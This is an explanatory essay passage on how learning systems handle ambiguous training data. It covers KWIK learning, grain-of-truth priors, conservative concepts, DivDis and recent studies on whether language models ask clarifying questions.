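A classifier's score is a poor guide to whether its task is ambiguous. If a network meant to recognize fruit has learned to detect daylight, it may give "not fruit" a probability of 99% for a banana in a dim kitchen. That probability depends only on the rule the network learned, not on the other rules it could have learned from the same training photographs.

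A method called *conformal prediction* comes closer. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one, say, 95% of the time, so an ambiguous picture tends to get both "fruit" and "not fruit". But this guarantee applies only when new pictures come from much the same source as the old ones, and the banana picture does not. Taylor and colleagues also wanted a stronger guarantee than 95%, because a single error could be very harmful in the systems they had in mind.

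### An algorithm that knows what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, described a kind of learning, KWIK for short, in which the learner may decline to answer but may not answer wrongly. Their simplest general algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a list of candidate rules and cross out any that contradict the examples so far.
2. For each new input, work out the answer under every remaining rule.
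3. If the answers agree, give that answer.
4. If they don't, answer "don't know", see the correct label, and cross out every rule that the label contradicts.

After the fruit teacher's photographs, seven conjunctions remain. The next input is an imported winter orange.

| Remaining rule | Answer for the orange | If the label is "yes" | If the label is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | yes | stays | goes |
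| Of summer | no | goes | stays |
| Grown in the US | no | goes | stays |
| Summer fruit | no | goes | stays |
| Fruit grown in the US | no | goes | stays |
| Of summer and grown in the US | no | goes | stays |
| Summer fruit grown in the US | no | goes | stays |

The rules give different answers, so the learner asks. The fruit teacher says "yes", which leaves only the rule "fruit", so the learner never needs to ask again. A teacher who was promoting local summer produce would say "no", which removes only "fruit". If the next input were an orange from Florida, the six remaining rules would give different answers, and the learner would ask again.

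The algorithm can't ask forever. It asks only when at least two rules disagree, so every label removes at least one rule. If H is the set of candidate rules, and the true rule is among them, then

number of wrong answers = 0, and number of "don't knows" ≤ |H| − 1

With seven rules, a teacher faces at most six questions. The teacher of local summer produce could face all six if the items came in an unlucky order, starting with the imported orange. The fruit teacher would face at most five.

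This holds even if an opponent chooses the inputs. Most guarantees in machine learning require new inputs to resemble the training examples, and a system that acts can easily break that condition, as the shopping robot did by searching for items that keep well. Other methods limit the number of mistakes instead. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an essay on this problem, objects that such a limit doesn't control when the mistakes happen, so one might come at a pivotal decision.

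Li and colleagues illustrate the value of admitting ignorance with a traveller who has to find the cheapest route across a small network. Each road's cost depends in an unknown way on three known features. The traveller tries the middle route first and pays 13. A learner that fits the simplest formula to the costs seen on that route estimates 14 for the top route, so it keeps taking the middle one. A KWIK learner notices that it has no evidence about one feature of the top route. It provisionally assumes that this feature adds nothing to the cost, tries the route, and finds that it costs 12.

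So far each label has been certain. But if people disagree about whether rhubarb is a fruit, the right answer may be a probability, such as the share of people who would say "yes". In that version the learner answers when the remaining rules agree to within a tolerance ε, and its answer counts as wrong only if it misses by more than ε. One person's opinion can't refute a rule about probabilities, so the learner has to ask about the same kind of item repeatedly. Li and colleagues give a number of questions T that is enough to estimate a single probability to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ:

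T ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, T comes to 185. Even a modest tolerance makes rhubarb an expensive item.

### When the right rule is missing

The guarantee depends on the true rule being on the list. One learner described earlier has the contrived feature G, which winter fruit lacks, in place of "fruit". An imported winter orange is not from summer, did not grow in the US and does not have G, so all six conjunctions that fit this learner's photographs answer "no". The learner rejects the orange without asking anybody, because the rule "fruit", which would answer "yes", is not on its list.

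Taylor and colleagues expect that the true rule will normally be missing from a learner's list, since the list is unlikely to contain a fully correct description of the real world. They would like a learner to notice when none of its rules models the inputs well and to flag its answers accordingly. One variant of KWIK learning allows for some cases where the true rule is missing, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for rules that are simple weighted sums.

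The other weakness is that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of rules, such as short lists or weighted sums of a few features. Knowing the form of the rule can greatly reduce how often a learner has to say "don't know". Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts fights and another always prevents them. With 20 regulars there are more than a million possible groups of customers, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner will say "don't know" at most 379 times while learning when a fight will break out.

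Conjunctions are much harder for a KWIK learner, although they look just as easy. With n features, a learner that may guess "no" whenever it is unsure will find the right conjunction after at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, or about a million for 40 features, because each "no" can rule out very few conjunctions. If an item has 20 of the 40 features, a "no" removes only the conjunctions that require nothing beyond those 20, which are 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ possible conjunctions, or about one in a million.

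If the learner considered all 256 rules for the fruit problem, it would never generalise. The rules that fit the photographs split evenly on every unlabelled kind of item, so it would have to ask about every one. A learner without an inductive bias avoids mistakes only because it never goes beyond what it has been told.

Part of this burden arises because the learner has to take inputs as they arrive. In *active learning*, the learner itself looks for the most useful question, as a teacher can choose the most useful examples. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* explains that if each question rules out half the remaining rules, log₂|H| questions are enough to find the right one among |H| rules, so twenty are enough for a million. But sometimes no question splits the rules evenly, as with the earlier set of "all fruit" and 400 rules that each leave out one fruit. The essay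 suggests that a learner might prefer "all fruit" because it is shorter to describe, but leaves open whether this would work. This preference would also bring back the reliance on simplicity that asking questions was supposed to reduce.

### A grain of truth

In her talk for MIRI, Taylor described an approach that replaces the list with degrees of belief. The learner starts with a *prior* Q, which gives each possible rule f a probability. There is also a better prior P, which the learner doesn't have. The aim is to do almost as well, on average, as a learner that had P from the start. That would be hopeless if Q could be wrong in any way whatever, so Taylor added a condition, the *grain of truth*:

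Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k, for every rule f

Suppose 90% of the people who take photographs like the fruit teacher's mean "fruit", and 10% mean "summer fruit grown in the US". A learner that gives each of the seven conjunctions a probability of 1/7 satisfies the condition with k = 6.3, because 0.9 / 6.3 = 1/7. The correct prior then makes up about 16% of the mixture that forms the learner's beliefs, but the learner can't identify which part that is.

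The condition is useful because it limits how badly the learner can underestimate a danger. Adding up the inequality over all the rules under which the learner would make a serious mistake gives

true probability of a serious mistake ≤ k × the learner's own estimate

If this learner asks questions until it estimates its chance of ever making a serious mistake at 0.1%, the true chance is at most 0.63%. If k were a million, the same estimate would give no useful limit on the true chance, and the learner would have to ask far more questions to be equally safe.

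Taylor reported promising initial results for some kinds of task but said the work was unfinished. A learner that gives "fruit" a probability of zero fails the condition for every k, so the learner still has to give the right rule some probability.

### Staying close to the examples

A learner could also refuse any case unlike its positive examples, which is the idea behind the conservative concepts that Yudkowsky proposed for making burritos. A conservative concept accepts as little as possible while remaining fairly simple. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with numbers. Somebody says "yes" to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which accepts 50 of the numbers up to 100. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" accepts nine, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" accepts seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts four, but it isn't simple,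 and it leaves the learner nothing new to make.

Taylor and colleagues suggest linking conservative concepts to ambiguity by including only the cases that are unambiguously positive. The fruit learner would then answer "yes" only when a fruit satisfies all seven conjunctions. This gives the rule "summer fruit grown in the US", which the teacher was trying to avoid.

Whether that matters depends on what the learner is for. A classifier that rejects bananas has failed at its task. A shopping robot that buys only peaches and cherries provides little variety, but it is much less likely to bring home something poisonous. It could also ask before buying a banana because the purchase is unusual, much as Arbital suggests that an AI should flag unusual steps in a plan for a person to check.

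One commenter there asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier trained to strongly avoid false positives. Developers can already do that by heavily penalising every wrongly accepted example. The reply was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. In the fruit photographs example, none of the seven conjunctions accepts a kettle, so all seven would incur zero penalty, however heavily developers penalised false positives.

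It is also not obvious in what respect the examples should be similar. A wax peach looks almost the same as a real one in a photograph, so a robot that compared pictures would accept it. According to Arbital, the concept therefore has to describe the objects that cause the pictures. Even then, a powerful system searching through all the things its concept allows might find one of the few that are dangerous.

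### Which ambiguities are worth a question?

Real photographs have far more than three features, and a learner that asked about all of them would ask more questions than its teacher could answer. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a hypothetical system that learns what people value from labelled examples. It spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second on differences in elevation, and the programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether the happy-looking, human-shaped things need to have brains. People find it obvious that having a brain matters more than elevation, but the system may not be able to learn this from the examples alone.

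Asking about borderline cases of a single rule doesn't solve this. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses the tank legend to show why. A person who saw the photographs might ask whether the lesson was about tanks or the weather. A learner that had settled on brightness could instead show its user meaningless fields of pixels at various levels of grey. The user, not understanding why, would mark them all "not a tank", and the learner would conclude that only very bright pictures count, so it would have found the exact boundary of the wrong rule.

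What it needs is a sense of which other rules a person might plausibly have meant. Suppose a question costs the fruit teacher one minute, and a learner with the wrong rule costs her 100 minutes of repairs. If p is the chance that the question reveals such an error, it is worth asking when

p × 100 > 1

A learner should ask about season if it thinks there is a 10% chance that she only meant summer fruit, but it shouldn't ask about the day of the week if it thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that she meant just fruit photographed on a Tuesday. The stakes also matter, so the question about brains would be worth asking even if the learner were almost sure of the answer.

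Such estimates are hard to get. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, and Tenenbaum's account of word learning, described earlier, could supply them. For the fruit learner, that account suggests that season is the feature to ask about. If the examples were chosen to illustrate "fruit", it would be a strange coincidence for all of them to be American summer fruit, and "summer fruit" is a phrase people use.

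Arbital describes a procedure for detecting this coincidence. The learner generates random instances of the concept it has learned, then checks whether it can tell them from the teacher's positive examples. A random list of fruit would include bananas and winter oranges, but her lists never include either. The learner should ask her about that difference, whereas a learner that relied on the size principle would have concluded without asking that she meant summer fruit.

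Some people think that this problem will largely take care of itself. One commenter on Arbital argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two competing interpretations, so the question is whether it is motivated to act on the prediction. Someone replied that a system still learning what a "user" is and what it means to "want" something can't use those ideas to settle its earlier uncertainties. The commenter agreed that easier inferences would have to support harder ones, and that somebody would have to think carefully about how. Soares similarly thinks that a system with a good model of people may already have the information, and that the difficulty is designing it to use that information in the right way. Language models make the commenter's first point easier to believe, since they can usually explain why a shopper would care about season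 and not about Tuesdays.

### Networks that learn several rules at once

A KWIK learner keeps a list of rules, while ordinary training produces a network with only one. Arbital also suggested blocking the rule a network has learned, then training the network again to see whether it can learn a substantially different one.

Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn built a system along these lines in 2022, called DivDis, short for *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It gives one network several outputs, or *heads*, each of which learns its own rule. The training data are labelled examples plus some unlabelled ones from the place where people will use the system. Leaving out a term that stops the heads from giving lopsided answers, training minimises

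errors of all heads on the labelled examples + λ × mutual information between the heads on the unlabelled examples

*Mutual information* measures how well one head's answers predict another's, and λ sets how much this counts. The heads therefore must agree about the teacher's photographs but can differ elsewhere.

The fruit teacher could add unlabelled pictures from a market and from people's homes. One head might learn to detect fruit and another to detect daylight. The system would then show her a picture on which the heads disagree, such as a banana in a dim kitchen, for her to label, and keep the head that matched her label. Lee, Yao and Finn reported that this method could find rules based on the intended feature in image and language tasks with very little extra labelling.

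DivDis in effect narrows an enormous number of possible rules to a few that a person can choose between. The intended rule still has to be among them, and two heads can't represent all three of "fruit", "summer fruit" and "things in daylight". The unlabelled pictures also have to contain the combinations that the training set lacked. Pictures from the same American farms in July would give the heads no useful examples on which to make different predictions.

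### Language models that ask, and that guess

A language model can ask, "Do you mean any fruit, or only summer fruit grown in the US?" Its training text also includes enough about people to give it some idea of which ambiguities matter to them. AmbiBench, discussed earlier, required models to label every sentence X or Y, so it measured only how well they guess.

Several studies from 2025 looked at whether models ask for missing information. *QuestBench*, by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, gives a model a problem with one missing fact and a list of questions, one of which would elicit that fact. Leading models did well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. They had trouble even with problems they could solve when given the missing fact. Solving a problem and recognising what it lacks seem to be partly separate skills.

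By default, models often guess instead of asking. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece at a time. Performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower on average than when the models got everything at once. The models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, attempt a full answer too early, and then rely too much on that attempt when the missing details arrived.

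Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi suspect that training encourages models to guess rather than ask, because raters usually judge one reply at a time. Suppose a request has two readings, and 70% of users mean the more common one. If a direct answer scores 1 when it matches what the user meant and 0 otherwise, guessing the common reading scores 0.7 on average. If raters give a clarifying question 0.5, training favours the guess. But if they waited for the model's answer after the user clarified, which would be right for everyone, and deducted 0.1 for the delay, asking would score 0.9.

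The three researchers tried this by simulating the rest of the conversation before judging the first reply. Models trained on those judgements asked more useful questions, and their final answers scored about 5% higher on a standard measure of how accurately they matched the users' intended readings. *CollabLLM*, which also rewards a model for how a whole conversation turns out, raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4% in a study with 201 people. It also learned to make suggestions, so questions may not explain the whole gain.

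Systems that act may find it harder to notice that information is missing than to get it by asking. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave coding agents software problems with important details removed. When the agents talked to a simulated user, they got much of the missing information and solved considerably more of the problems. But they were poor at telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they often had no reason to ask. These studies used older models, and newer ones may well ask more often.
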